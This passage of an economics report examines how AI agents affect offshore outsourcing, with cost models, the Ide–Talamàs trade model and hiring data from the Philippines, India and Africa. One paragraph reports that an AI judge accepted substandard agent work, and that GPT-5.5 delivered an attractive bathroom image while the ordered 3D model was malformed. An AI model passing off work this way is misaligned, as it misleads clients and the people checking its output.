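The client saves about 17 cents for every minute of home labour that moves abroad, whatever the machine costs. When checking takes 10 minutes, the saving falls only from 17% to 13%, but it falls by five-sixths in dollars. The dollar saving has to cover recruiting, contracts and training. If setting up a team abroad costs $20,000, the client needs 12,000 units to recover that with the agent, up from 2,000 before.

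If clients bought six times as much work, the checker abroad would work as many hours as the worker did before. The price of a unit has fallen by 77%, from $50 to $11.33, so a large increase is possible. A small company that could never afford custom software might order some. But a bank won't get six times as many calls about blocked cards because answering them is cheaper.

The example also assumes that the agent always succeeds. A client who can't tell in advance which jobs the agent will get right could give it every job first, have someone check the results, and pay a person to do the ones it fails from scratch. The next table applies the scores from the Remote Labor Index to that approach, still at $3 a unit.

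| Share of jobs the agent gets right | Expected cost at home | Expected cost abroad |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $60 | $50 |
| 2.5% | $71.50 | $60 |
| 15.8% | $63.50 | $53.50 |
| 41.3% | $48 | $40.50 |
| 100% | $13 | $11.33 |

Trying the agent first saves money once it gets about 22% of jobs right. With the best score of July 2026 it would have wasted money, and with the best score of November it cuts costs by about a fifth. A client who uses the agent and hires at home now pays slightly less than one who hires abroad without it. Using the agent and hiring abroad is still cheapest, and hiring abroad still saves about $7.50, most of what it saved before. But the worker abroad has lost a quarter of her hours per unit.

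A price of $3 for an hour of human work is plausible for the cheaper models and probably optimistic for the best one. The Center for AI Safety let agents spend up to $50 on each project, and up to $150 for Fable 5 because its prices were higher. For the median project of 11.5 hours, those limits come to about $4 and $13 for an hour of human work, though the agents often spent less. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price for the newer model, $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes. At those prices, $3 pays for 75,000 tokens of writing if the model reads nothing, but an agent working through a client's files also has to read them.

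A higher price for the agent would delay automation most where labour is cheap, but only until the price fell. Suppose the agent costs $13 a unit and gets 41.3% of jobs right. A client who would otherwise spend $60 on a worker at home would spend about $58 by trying the agent first. A client who already hires abroad for $50 would spend almost $51, and so should not use the agent. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, similarly observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

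The time spent checking may matter more than either price. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge tuned to match human judgments of older models' work. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%, so nearly two-thirds of the work it accepted was not good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the client had ordered was malformed. Only someone who opened the 3D file would notice. At ten minutes of checking per hour of work, the median project would get almost two hours. That should be enough time to open the files, but the checker also needs the skill to judge them, which a beginner in either country probably lacks.

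### Workers, experts and agents in two regions

The cost example takes wages as given and looks at one client. Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, economists at IESE Business School in Spain, have a model in which wages, jobs and trade all adjust to AI. *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (2025), published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* in 2026, describes the two-region version. It builds on the one-region model in their *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), which sets out how firms work.

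People in the model solve problems in cognitive work, such as handling a customer's complaint or drafting a contract. Each person has a level of knowledge, z, between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems she can solve alone. She learns how hard a problem is only by trying it. If she solves it, she produces one unit of output; if she doesn't, she produces nothing.

People can do better by forming teams. Workers with less knowledge try the problems first and pass on the ones that defeat them to an expert, whom Ide and Talamàs call a solver. Each request takes a fraction h of the expert's time, whether or not she knows the answer. A firm hires just enough workers to fill her day, so the number of workers, n, satisfies

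h × n × (1 − z) = 1

Suppose that workers solve 60% of problems alone and that each request for help takes a tenth of the expert's time. One expert can then support n = 1 / (0.1 × 0.4) = 25 workers. If the expert can solve 90% of problems, the team solves 90% of what its workers attempt, or 22.5 units. Working separately, the same 26 people would produce 15.9 units. If the workers could solve 80% alone, the expert could support 50 of them.

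If the economy is split into a rich region and an emerging one, the rich region has more people with a lot of knowledge, so it specialises in solving hard problems, while the emerging region specialises in routine work. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* gives the example of American companies that moved call centres to India and the Philippines but kept their research laboratories at home.

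In the model, AI turns compute (computing power) into agents. All agents have the same knowledge and can do whatever a person with that knowledge can do. All the compute is in the rich region, and there is so much of it that some agents have to work without a human partner. An agent working alone earns its owner the value of the problems it solves, so firms pay that much to rent any agent. If agents solve 60% of problems, the rent is 0.6.

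The effect depends on how much the agents know. Ide and Talamàs call AI basic if it knows about as much as the people who did routine work before, and advanced or sophisticated if it knows as much as the experts did. The table applies the profit formulas from their earlier paper to three invented people, again with h = 0.1. Pay is in units of output, where a person who solved every problem alone would earn 1.

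| Share of problems the person can solve alone | Pay if AI solves 60% | Pay if AI solves 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | At least 0.56 | At least 0.85 |
| 80% | 5 | About 0.9 |
| 95% | 8.75 | 5 |

With basic AI, a person who can solve 80% of problems becomes the expert for 25 agents. Each agent produces 0.8 with her help and costs 0.6, so she earns 25 × 0.2 = 5. With sophisticated AI, her knowledge is worth much less because agents can solve more problems than she can. She does routine work instead and asks an agent when she is stuck. A person who can solve only 40% of problems does better with sophisticated AI because she gets better advice.

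These changes alter trade between the regions. Basic agents run on computers in the rich region, which gives it a huge supply of routine workers and too few experts to help them. Its experts who used to help workers abroad switch to helping the agents. In the emerging region, the most able routine workers become experts too, and some of them can help agents that run in the rich region. A software engineer in Bengaluru who used to write routine code for a Boston company might now correct code that 25 agents write for the same company. The rich region's net exports of problem-solving fall, and it becomes a net importer if enough people in the emerging region become experts. The least knowledgeable workers in the emerging region do badly, because agents compete with them and their best advisers have left to work with agents.

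Sophisticated agents reinforce the old pattern. They run in the rich region but can advise people anywhere, so that region exports their advice. They add to its supply of expertise and raise demand for people to do the routine work that this expertise supports, many of them in the emerging region. A local expert in Bengaluru now competes with an agent in Virginia that gives better answers at a lower price.

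Governments might respond by limiting what AI agents may do on their own. If AI can only advise people, it no longer competes with routine workers, and its advice becomes cheap because the compute has no other use. Ide and Talamàs find that a worldwide limit of this kind shifts the benefits towards less skilled workers but lowers total output. A limit in the emerging region alone does little for less skilled workers and harms the region's most knowledgeable people. This is probably because clients abroad can still use agents to do the work that the region used to export, while its own experts can't use them to do more. For example, if the Philippines banned AI agents in its call centres, an American bank could still use agents to answer its calls.

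### Which case fits the agents of late 2026

The model's trade results depend on assumptions that hold better in some real-world cases than in others. Its figures come from simulations that use no outside data, according to the published replication code (2025), so they don't measure how large any effect is in practice.

The model's most important assumption for offshore workers is that there are always more problems worth solving than people and agents to solve them, which rules out unemployment. It is also why sophisticated AI is good for routine workers in the model. An agent that could take a call itself has equally valuable work to do elsewhere, so a person takes the call with the agent's advice. Real call centres get a limited number of calls. If an agent can handle 90% of them alone, the client will probably let it, and the workers who were supposed to benefit from its advice will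 lose the calls it would have helped with. The cost example assumes instead that clients buy the same amount of work as before, which leaves the checker abroad with a sixth of her former hours. Any trade falls between the two, with software closer to the model and customer support closer to the cost example.

The model also puts knowledge on a single scale, so an agent that can solve a hard problem can solve every easier one, which isn't true of AI agents in late 2026. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying AI model, had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, while agents still fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. By the economic model's definitions, agents are sophisticated in mathematics but basic on projects that need a 3D program or judgement about layout, where they know less than the professional.

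The basic case better fits most of the work that poorer countries now sell. An agent that finishes 41% of projects to a professional standard still needs help with the rest. The senior freelancers in Hasan's study who finish software that clients began with AI are already experts supporting a machine, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that beginners lose their place, which matches freelancers' accounts and platform data. But this describes AI this year. If the index keeps rising at anything like its recent pace, many people who now count as experts by this standard will soon no longer qualify.

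Distance deserves more attention than it gets in the model. Suppose the Bengaluru engineer needs twice as long for each request, because she works at night or doesn't know the client's systems. With h at 0.2, she can support 12.5 agents instead of 25, and her pay falls from 5 to 2.5, which is still three times what she would earn working alone. But a Boston client has to trust her to catch mistakes that nobody else will see, and many clients hesitate to hire South Asians even for small coding jobs.

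### Wages converge, incomes diverge

Heckscher-Ohlin theory explains trade by what each country has plenty of. Poor countries have many workers and little capital, so they export things that take a lot of labour. This raises the demand for labour there and lowers it in rich countries. Under strict conditions, wages for the same work end up equal everywhere. Applied to AI, the theory implies that wages can converge while incomes move further apart, because the rich country owns the AI.

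Suppose two countries each have 100 workers, and each worker delivers one unit of work an hour. Barriers to trade keep the wage at $60 an hour in the rich country and $15 in the poor one, so the rich country earns four times as much. Then people in the rich country build 900 AI agents, each of which also delivers one unit an hour and costs $3 an hour to run. Work now crosses the border freely and sells for $20 a unit wherever it comes from.

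| Income per hour | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Wages before AI | $6,000 | $1,500 |
| Wages after AI | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Profit from AI agents | $15,300 | $0 |
| Total after AI | $17,300 | $2,000 |

The wage gap between the two countries has disappeared and workers in the poor country earn a third more, but the rich country's total income is now almost nine times the poor country's. Within the rich country, workers have lost two-thirds of their pay, while the owners of AI agents have gained far more than the workers lost. A study of freelancers' rates alone would find that the poor country had gained, but it would miss the gap in total income.

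The result depends on the price of a unit. At $10, workers in the poor country would be worse off than before. If owners kept adding agents until the price fell to the $3 running cost, they would earn no profit, workers everywhere would get $3 a unit, and all the gain would go to buyers. Most buyers of offshore work are also in rich countries. So ownership of AI matters a great deal if compute stays scarce or a few companies dominate, and less if competition drives down the price of AI, though poor countries may fall behind either way.

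The example makes several other doubtful assumptions. It treats a worker in Lahore, a worker in Ohio and an agent as interchangeable, but clients on freelance platforms plainly have preferences. If clients kept some preference for people nearby, wages would converge less. The example also assumes that both groups of workers produce the same amount per hour, which power cuts and missing training prevent, and that everyone who wants work at the going price finds it. Correcting these assumptions would not give the poor country a share of the $15,300.

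Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz made a broader version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021). They feared, as the UNDP later did, that AI could undo developing countries' economic gains. Technology that saves labour lowers the value of labour, which is these countries' most abundant resource, and technology that saves raw materials hurts the countries that export them. AI also tends to let one or a few companies, mostly in rich countries, win nearly all of a market. A government can tax the winners in its own country and compensate the losers, but no institution does this between countries, so a poor country can lose as a whole even if the world gains. Korinek and Stiglitz wrote before AI agents could do paid work, and their paper analyses economic forces and policies rather than measuring offshoring. Their point about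 compensation still applies, because it doesn't depend on what AI can do in a given year.

They proposed reforms to global economic rules that would share the gains more widely. A newer paper, *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), proposes taxing the use of AI, which could raise money wherever people use it. According to the paper, the advanced chips needed for the best models are concentrated in a few rich countries, the "Compute North", and the rest of the world has to rent from them. Even the companies a step behind the leaders, such as Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, are in wealthy countries. Only these wealthy countries can decide how to tax AI companies, which is why the paper favors taxing usage.

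This would help a country whose people and companies use a lot of AI, but it would do less for one that exports services. When a bank in Ohio moves its calls from Manila to an AI agent running in Virginia, no one in the Philippines is using the agent. The Philippine government loses the income tax that the call-centre workers paid and has nothing new to tax. A tax on usage would compensate it only if the United States agreed to share the revenue. Even if data centres were built in poorer countries, most of the profit would still leave as long as foreign companies owned them.

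### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the phrase "drop-in remote worker" in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He meant an agent that joins a company like a new employee, reads its documents, messages colleagues and uses the same software. This prospect is especially worrying for poorer countries, because the qualities that make a job easy to send abroad also make it easy to give to an agent. Like an offshore worker, an agent can follow written instructions, work on a computer, and return files or talk on the phone. A company that has documented a process for an outsourcing firm in Manila can give an agent the same instructions. Its employees at home, who settle things in meetings and know which customers need careful handling, are harder to replace.

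Lower wages would not make the offshore worker competitive. In the cost example, even if she worked for free, the client would still pay $15 an hour in distance costs. That comes to $25 a unit, compared with $13 for an agent with a checker in the client's country. Agents are also improving faster than workers can retrain. A freelancer who started a one-year course in October 2025, when the index stood at 2.5%, would have finished just before it reached 41.3%.

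AI agents complete two in five freelance projects without a person, so they no longer fit the description of generative AI that sceptics gave in 2024. Baldwin (2024), the trade economist who had predicted telemigration, said in slides that generative AI "doesn't automate work" but helps the people who do it. He compared it to Microsoft Office and cited studies in which the least skilled workers gained most. This was a fairly good description of the chatbots of the time.

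Brand and Burnham (2026), reviewing the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI had automated a whole profession. Someone still has to work out what the client wants, notice when the brief is wrong, and take responsibility for the result. Epoch's November results support this, since models that did well on the index still could not do the staff's work to the staff's standard. The $13 unit cost also applies only to jobs the agent gets right. At a 41.3% success rate, using the agent with a home-country worker as backup costs $48 a unit, and an offshore worker who uses the same agent is still cheaper.

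This reply is persuasive for an engineer in a captive centre in Bengaluru who has looked after the same billing system for six years. It is much less persuasive for a freelancer who sells logos or short videos to strangers, because her work is as well defined and self-contained as the projects in the test.

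## Jobs in the outsourcing industries of India, the Philippines and Africa

Call-centre companies and large IT firms sign contracts with clients, often for several years, and decide how many people to hire, so their staff don't bid for each job as freelancers do. These companies and their industry associations publish staff numbers, which should make large job losses easier to see than on a freelance platform. By late 2026 the industry was still growing in both India and the Philippines, but hiring had slowed sharply.

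### The Philippines

The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned $40 billion, according to its trade association, IBPAP. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), by the economist J.C. Punongbayan in The Straits Times, reports that employment grew by 3.7% that year. Call centres and related back-office services added about 60,000 people and now employ 1.68 million. Employment in the industry had grown faster in 2023, by 8.2%, according to Ammachchi's *The Philippine Paradox* (2026).

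In July 2026 IBPAP lowered its targets for 2028. It cut the jobs target from 2.5 million to a range of 1.85 million to 2.14 million, the bottom of which is slightly below current employment. News reports often give only the top of the range as the new target. Quiambao's *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (2026) gives the new range for revenue. The growth rates and revenue per worker in the table are calculated from these figures.

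| | 2025 | Old target for 2028 | New range for 2028, bottom | New range for 2028, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1.9 million | 2.5 million | 1.85 million | 2.14 million |
| Revenue | $40 billion | $59 billion | $43.3 billion | $50.5 billion |
| Job growth needed per year | | 9.6% | −0.9% | 4.0% |
| Revenue growth needed per year | | 13.8% | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Revenue per worker | $21,100 | $23,600 | $23,400 | $23,600 |

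Punongbayan argues that the cut is partly a correction of ambitious expectations and does not by itself show that AI has reduced employment. The old target required growth of 9.6% a year from an industry that was growing by 3.7%. Before the revision, IBPAP's target for 2026 was 1.97 million jobs, according to Ayeng's *IBPAP finalizing 2026 growth forecast* (2026), which would have left more than half a million jobs to add in two years.

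IBPAP cut its targets for jobs and revenue by the same proportion, about 14% at the top of the range and 26% at the bottom. If it had concluded only that AI would let Filipino firms do the same work with fewer people, it would have cut jobs by more than revenue. The new targets mean that the country will sell less than IBPAP had hoped. AI could still be the cause, because a bank that moves its calls from Manila to an AI agent takes away both the revenue and the jobs. But so could slow growth in the clients' own business, and the targets don't show which.

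Industry totals can also hide job losses. Philippine employers may put workers on "floating status", in which they remain employed but have no work for up to six months. Former employees of TTEC, an American call-centre company, allege that it did this to at least 1,500 people, and that they lost their jobs because the telecoms company Verizon had ended its contract. Ammachchi doesn't say why Verizon left, so AI may have had nothing to do with it. But Concentrix, a larger rival, has announced a site in Quezon City for 4,000 workers, and Omega Healthcare is talking about doubling its Philippine staff to 5,000 by the end of 2026.

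### Falling unemployment and the Jevons paradox

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks unemployment data show that AI has not displaced offshore workers (Rogelberg, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*, Fortune, August 2026). Between 2021 and July 2026, unemployment fell from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from around 7% to 6% in India. Slok argues that mass displacement of office workers would appear in these two countries first, because outsourcing accounts for a large share of their employment.

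These industries employ a small share of workers in the Philippines and India. The Philippine industry employs roughly 4% of a labour force of about 50 million. India's technology sector employs about six million people, or 1% of a labour force of around 600 million. If AI had eliminated a tenth of these jobs and nobody who lost one had found other work, unemployment would have risen by about 0.4 percentage points in the Philippines and 0.1 points in India. Changes that small would not be noticeable beside a four-point fall.

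The fall is also measured from the pandemic, when lockdowns had put many people out of work, so much of it is probably recovery. Losing an office job doesn't always show up as unemployment in the statistics. About 90% of South Asian workers are in informal employment, and a former call-centre agent who starts selling phone credit from a stall counts as employed, even if she earns half as much.

Slok's other evidence is more relevant because it is about the industry itself. He says call-centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million. The 2 million figure seems to cover the whole outsourcing industry, including IT services. The growth is real, but most of those years came before ChatGPT.

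Slok's explanation is the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. In the same way, Slok says, companies buy more call-centre work when AI makes it cheaper. But jobs grow only if clients buy enough extra work to outweigh the rise in each agent's output, which was 15% in the customer support study. If that were happening on a large scale, hiring would probably have sped up after 2022, but it slowed. It might have slowed even more without AI, so the slowdown doesn't refute him.

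Slok is right that the industry hasn't collapsed. An American call-centre worker earns about $2,866 a month on average, and a Filipino one earns between $243 and $1,948, so clients still have a strong reason to hire abroad when they need a person.

### India's large IT companies

India's technology sector expected revenue of more than $315 billion in the financial year to March 2026, according to Policy Circle's *India's outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom*. Captive centres, a growing part of Indian technology work, earned $98.4 billion that year, according to Business Standard's *India to add 800 GCCs, 1 million jobs by 2030* (2026). Exports have held up well. The Dutch bank ING estimates that software services exports have risen from 3.3% of India's GDP before the pandemic to 5.2%, according to Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says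 ING* (2026).

Hiring has not kept up. India's five largest IT services companies, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra, together added only 3,097 people between April and September 2025, less than 0.3% of their workforce. They added 16,055 in the same months of 2026, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026).

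Hiring apart from the layoffs was probably weaker in 2026 than in 2025, despite the apparent recovery. The 2025 figure was so low mainly because TCS had laid off nearly 20,000 people. Without those layoffs, the five companies would have added about 23,000 that year, more than they did in 2026.

The companies' results also vary a lot from quarter to quarter, so a single quarter's figure is weak evidence about AI's effect. HCLTech's workforce fell by 3,292 between April and June 2026, the sharpest fall in at least five quarters, according to *HCLTech Workforce Declines 3,292 in Q1* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. In the next quarter it added 6,450 people, the most in four years, and reached a record 230,339, according to Prokerala's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). Over the year its staff grew by 1.6%. Infosys added 4,480 people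 in that quarter but only 551 over the year, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026).

Other counts are less favourable. The staffing firm Xpheno found that headcount at major Indian IT companies fell by 3% in 2026, according to Mathrubhumi's *Indian IT Headcount Falls 3% in 2026 as Exits Outpace New Hires* (2026). This conflicts with the companies' own results, perhaps because Xpheno counted only IT and engineering staff. Business Today's *Tech layoffs in India in 2026* (2026) counts more than 18,000 jobs cut or at risk this year at Indian and foreign companies. That is about 0.3% of the sector's workforce, and the count leaves out new hires.

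Technology job openings fell to a 28-month low in June, although companies still wanted people with AI, cloud and cybersecurity skills, according to Business Today's *IT hiring falls to 28 month low* (2026). Neeti Sharma, who runs the recruitment firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that hiring for such specialised work is growing by about 16% a year while IT hiring overall has fallen by 3%. People who lose jobs in software maintenance or manual testing often lack the skills for these specialised jobs.

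### Job advertisements after ChatGPT

Staff numbers can't show what would have happened without AI. The World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025) tries to estimate this for South Asia, using 28 million online job listings from August 2020 to early 2025. The listings come from Lightcast, which collects advertisements from job sites. The report gives each occupation one score for exposure to AI and another for complementarity, meaning how far the job still needs a person. Lawyers and architects score high on both, while call-centre agents and software developers score high on exposure but low on complementarity.

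They then used difference-in-differences. For each occupation and month, they estimated:

log(listings) = constant + β × (after ChatGPT × AI exposure) + occupation effect + month effect

The occupation effect accounts for some jobs always having more listings than others, and the month effect accounts for changes common to all jobs. β measures how much more slowly listings grew in exposed occupations after November 2022. The economists also estimated β separately for four groups of occupations, from the least to the most complementary.

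Monthly job listings fell by about 20% in the white-collar occupations most exposed to AI and least complementary to it. Listings for call-centre agents fell by 24% relative to those for machine operators, who have little exposure. Listings for exposed jobs with high complementarity followed a similar trend to those for unexposed jobs.

The 20% fall is relative to less exposed occupations, though articles about the study often report it as if there were fewer advertisements than before. Listings for the most exposed jobs with low complementarity grew by 41% on average, while those for the least exposed jobs grew by 96%. AI may have greatly slowed the growth of the most exposed jobs, but the listings don't show them disappearing.

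The estimate for the outsourcing industry itself is larger. After ChatGPT's release, listings for business services jobs, which the Bank defined as IT, software and back-office work, grew 35% more slowly than other listings, and the wages they offered fell 8% relative to the rest. India's technology exports kept rising quickly over the same period.

AI may have caused only part of the drop in listings, which began almost as soon as ChatGPT came out. Few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within a few months. American interest rates had also risen steeply in 2022, ending a boom in technology hiring. Even without AI, that would have hurt software developers more than lawyers and architects, which is the pattern the Bank attributes to complementarity. The end of the boom is a weaker explanation for the drop in call-centre listings, since the boom was mostly in technology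 jobs.

The data also mostly cover office jobs in Indian cities, and Lightcast's coverage changed over time. One advertisement can be for fifty positions. However, the estimate may be too low for 2026, because the data end in early 2025, before AI agents could finish many tasks alone. According to Policy Circle, a World Bank update from April 2026 found slower hiring at multinationals' local subsidiaries and at firms that supply global value chains.

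### Older AI in Indian companies

Earlier evidence comes from before generative AI, when companies used machine learning mostly to make predictions, such as turning handwriting on a mortgage form into text. In *AI, firms and wages*, Copestake, Pople and Stapleton (2021) used advertisements from India's largest jobs website between 2010 and 2019. They couldn't see directly which firms used AI, so they treated advertisements for AI specialists as a sign that a firm did. These rose from 0.37% of advertisements in 2015 to 1.03% in 2019.

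Simply comparing firms that hired AI specialists with firms that didn't would mislead if, for example, struggling firms turned to AI to save money. Copestake and colleagues therefore measured how much the mix of jobs each firm advertised in 2010–12 overlapped with what patented AI was designed to do, and used this overlap to predict which firms would later hire AI specialists. The patents came from advances outside India, so the firms' own troubles could hardly have caused them.

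When a firm's advertisements for AI jobs grew 1% faster, growth in its other job advertisements between 2010–12 and 2017–19 was 3.6 percentage points lower, and growth in the typical pay offered for those other jobs was 2.6 points lower. There were far too few new AI jobs to make up for the lower growth in other jobs.

These results support the view that AI reduces hiring in poorer countries as well as rich ones. But Copestake and colleagues left out the IT sector, because it produces AI as well as using it, so the study doesn't cover TCS or Infosys. It also covers only firms that existed throughout the period. New companies, or firms that won customers from those in the study, could have hired some of the people who missed out on jobs there.

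### Three explanations for slow hiring

Revenue is growing while hiring is slow. There are three plausible explanations, and each should produce different evidence. AI may let each worker do more. Clients may be buying little new work, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI. Or clients may already want to replace outsourced workers with AI but have to wait until their contracts end.

| Explanation | What else should happen | What has happened so far |
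|---|---|---|
| Workers produce more with AI | Revenue per worker or profit margins rise | Indian margins are steady; Philippine revenue per worker rose about 1% in 2025 |
| Clients buy little new work | Revenue and staff both grow slowly | Both are growing slowly at the large Indian firms |
| Contracts have not ended yet | Revenue falls as contracts come up for renewal | No general fall yet, but clients are demanding large price cuts |

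Indian firms kept their margins while costs rose, which suggests higher productivity. TCS held its operating margin at 24% and Infosys at 21% between July and September 2026, partly because of AI, according to Dhruvaraj's *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (2026). HCLTech's revenue in rupees was 13.9% higher in the June quarter than a year earlier, even as it cut staff, though a weaker rupee would inflate that figure.

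Productivity could have risen by more than revenue per worker, because clients may take the gain through lower prices. Reuters reported in August that clients were demanding steep price cuts and that IT firms were increasingly tying their fees to results instead of hours worked (carried by Deccan Chronicle as *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts*, 2026). A firm paid for results keeps the savings from higher productivity only until the client negotiates a lower fee.

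Weak demand fits the Indian numbers best. Excluding currency changes, revenue in the three months to September rose from the previous quarter by 2.3% at HCLTech, 1.2% at Infosys and 0.5% at TCS, and was flat at Wipro, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). Gaurav Vasu, who heads the research firm UnearthInsight, told Business Standard that headcount is still growing roughly in line with revenue, whose growth he puts at 2% to 4% a year. If AI had already broken that link, headcount should be growing more slowly than revenue. The rating agency Crisil expects growth in both to stay weak this financial year and next, as Sangeetha G reported in *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (2026).

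AI may itself be contributing to weak demand. A client may order less from TCS because its own staff now write software with AI, or because it's waiting to see what next year's models can do. Proposed American restrictions on offshoring may also be making clients of Philippine firms hesitate.

The delay from contracts is the hardest to rule out. Suppose that an outsourcing firm earns $100 million a year from four-year contracts, a quarter of which come up for renewal each year. If every client that renews cuts its spending by 30% because of AI, the firm loses $7.5 million in the first year. If it also wins $10 million of new work, its revenue still grows by 2.5%. These figures are invented, but Indian firms report growth close to 2.5%. Growth like this could hide deep cuts by every client that has had the chance to make them.

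If the same firm won no new work, it would shrink by 7.5% a year. This would appear in contract renewals before it appeared in total revenue or staff numbers, but firms rarely publish how a contract's price and size change when it is renewed. Business Standard's *The great IT reset* (2026) warns that firms that rely on cheap labour face less traditional work and lower margins on it.

### Entry-level jobs

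Beginners may face the same problem in outsourcing firms as on freelance platforms. Punongbayan worries that the firms will want experienced workers while cutting the jobs where people gain experience. He suggests paid apprenticeships and supervised promotion into harder work.

The World Bank's listings support this concern. After ChatGPT's release, listings for entry-level jobs as exposed to AI as a software developer's grew 21% more slowly than those for entry-level jobs as exposed as an electrician's. There was no such gap among more senior jobs. Relative to less exposed occupations, listings in more exposed ones fell by 24% for jobs that required only secondary school and did not change for jobs that required a degree.

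The large IT firms are still hiring many graduates, whom Indian companies call freshers. The table compares the number of freshers hired with the change in total staff. TCS's figures come from Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026), though the article's text gives the increase as 4,258. The other firms' figures come from the reports above.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Change in total staff | Freshers hired | Change in all other staff |
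|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | July to September | +4,258 | 10,000 | about −5,700 |
| Infosys | April to September | about +4,500 | 8,000 | about −3,500 |
| HCLTech | April to September | +3,158 | 7,192 | about −4,000 |

At all three companies, the number of experienced staff fell and graduates took their place. Some of this is normal, because more than a tenth of their staff leave each year and graduates cost less than the people they replace. But this shift is the opposite of what the listings suggest. Sharma says that job losses are concentrated among people with five to twelve years of experience, in software maintenance, manual testing and basic technical support.

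The two sets of data cover different people. IT companies recruit many of their entry-level workers directly from engineering colleges, so these jobs may not appear on the sites that Lightcast searches. The listings that fell most asked only for a secondary education, so they were aimed at people applying for work such as data entry or phone support, not at engineering graduates. The listings data also ends in early 2025. Among workers starting their careers, those without degrees are therefore probably at greatest risk, while in IT the risk has spread to people in mid-career.

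Graduates are also at risk. Wipro had hired only 1,000 new graduates on campuses by October, although it plans to reach at least last year's total of 7,500 by March. TCS expects to hire 25,000 this financial year and Infosys 20,000. Firms can cut these large intakes quickly, because not hiring someone costs less than a layoff and attracts less attention.

### What Klarna kept for people

The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in a month, which was two-thirds of its chats and equal to the work of 700 full-time employees. It expected the system to add $40 million to its profits that year. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that too much focus on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began hiring people again while keeping the AI. *A Key Moment for a Growing Sector* (Shiemaa Ahmed, 2026)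 describes the case.

Klarna's own figures suggest that its AI handled the easier conversations. The AI's 2.3 million conversations, divided among 700 employees, come to about 3,300 each per month, or more than 150 every working day. That leaves about three minutes per conversation, although agents often handle several chats at once. A typical chat in the customer support study took about 40 minutes. Ahmed argues that people are still needed for unusual or sensitive requests, where judgement and empathy matter most.

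This affects how many jobs disappear. Suppose that out of every three customers, two have simple questions that take an agent three minutes each, and one has a dispute that takes 15 minutes. If AI answers both simple questions, it handles two-thirds of the chats but saves only six of the agent's 21 minutes, or 29% of the work. The remaining job is harder, and a new recruit no longer has easy questions to practise on.

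Klarna's return to hiring doesn't prove that AI can't do customer service. Klarna used the AI of early 2024, and newer models can handle more of the unusual cases. It never went back to having people answer everything, and Ahmed doesn't say how many people it hired or in which countries. In September 2025, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American software company Salesforce, said that it had cut 4,000 customer service jobs because AI meant it needed fewer people. Even companies that go back to using people will probably send fewer simple calls to call centres in Manila.

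### Africa

Outsourcing in Africa is growing, as Ahmed reports, but from a much smaller base than in India or the Philippines. South Africa, Egypt, Morocco and Kenya are among the main locations. Governments and development organisations hope the industry will create jobs for the many young people entering the labour market. Starting late has an advantage, because new firms can plan for AI from the beginning and have fewer existing jobs to lose. But they would usually start with simple customer support and data work, as India and the Philippines did, which is the work clients can now most easily give to AI.

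Some Africans work directly for foreign companies. WeeTracker's *How Much Africa's Remote Workers Earn* (2025) summarises a survey of 1,006 remote workers in six African technology hubs by Rayda, a company that manages laptops and other equipment for employers. People with one to three years of experience typically earned $500 to $1,000 a month, and senior staff $3,000 to $7,000. A senior software engineer in Nigeria earns about $1,500 on average from a local employer. The jobs most at risk from AI were customer support, data entry and content writing, through which many Africans first found remote work. About 63% of the workers said they were learning AI skills.

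The survey found that 42.9% of workers earned between $1,000 and $2,000 a month and 14.3% earned more than $3,000, and that 85.7% of employers expected AI to have a significant effect on certain jobs. Those percentages are 3/7, 1/7 and 6/7, rounded to one decimal place. This may be a coincidence, but some of the results may rest on far fewer than 1,006 answers. The survey also reached only people who had remote jobs, so it can't show how many people had already lost one to AI. Rayda benefits when companies hire remote staff.

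A software developer in Lagos told Rayda that he spends about $150 a month on two internet connections and a backup power system. He thinks it's worth it because he earns three times what a local employer would pay. For a beginner earning $500 to $1,000 a month, the same setup would take 15% to 30% of her pay. If AI removes the support and data-entry jobs, she would have to pay for it before earning anything from a foreign employer.

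## Foreign investment in offshore work, and US proposals to restrict offshoring

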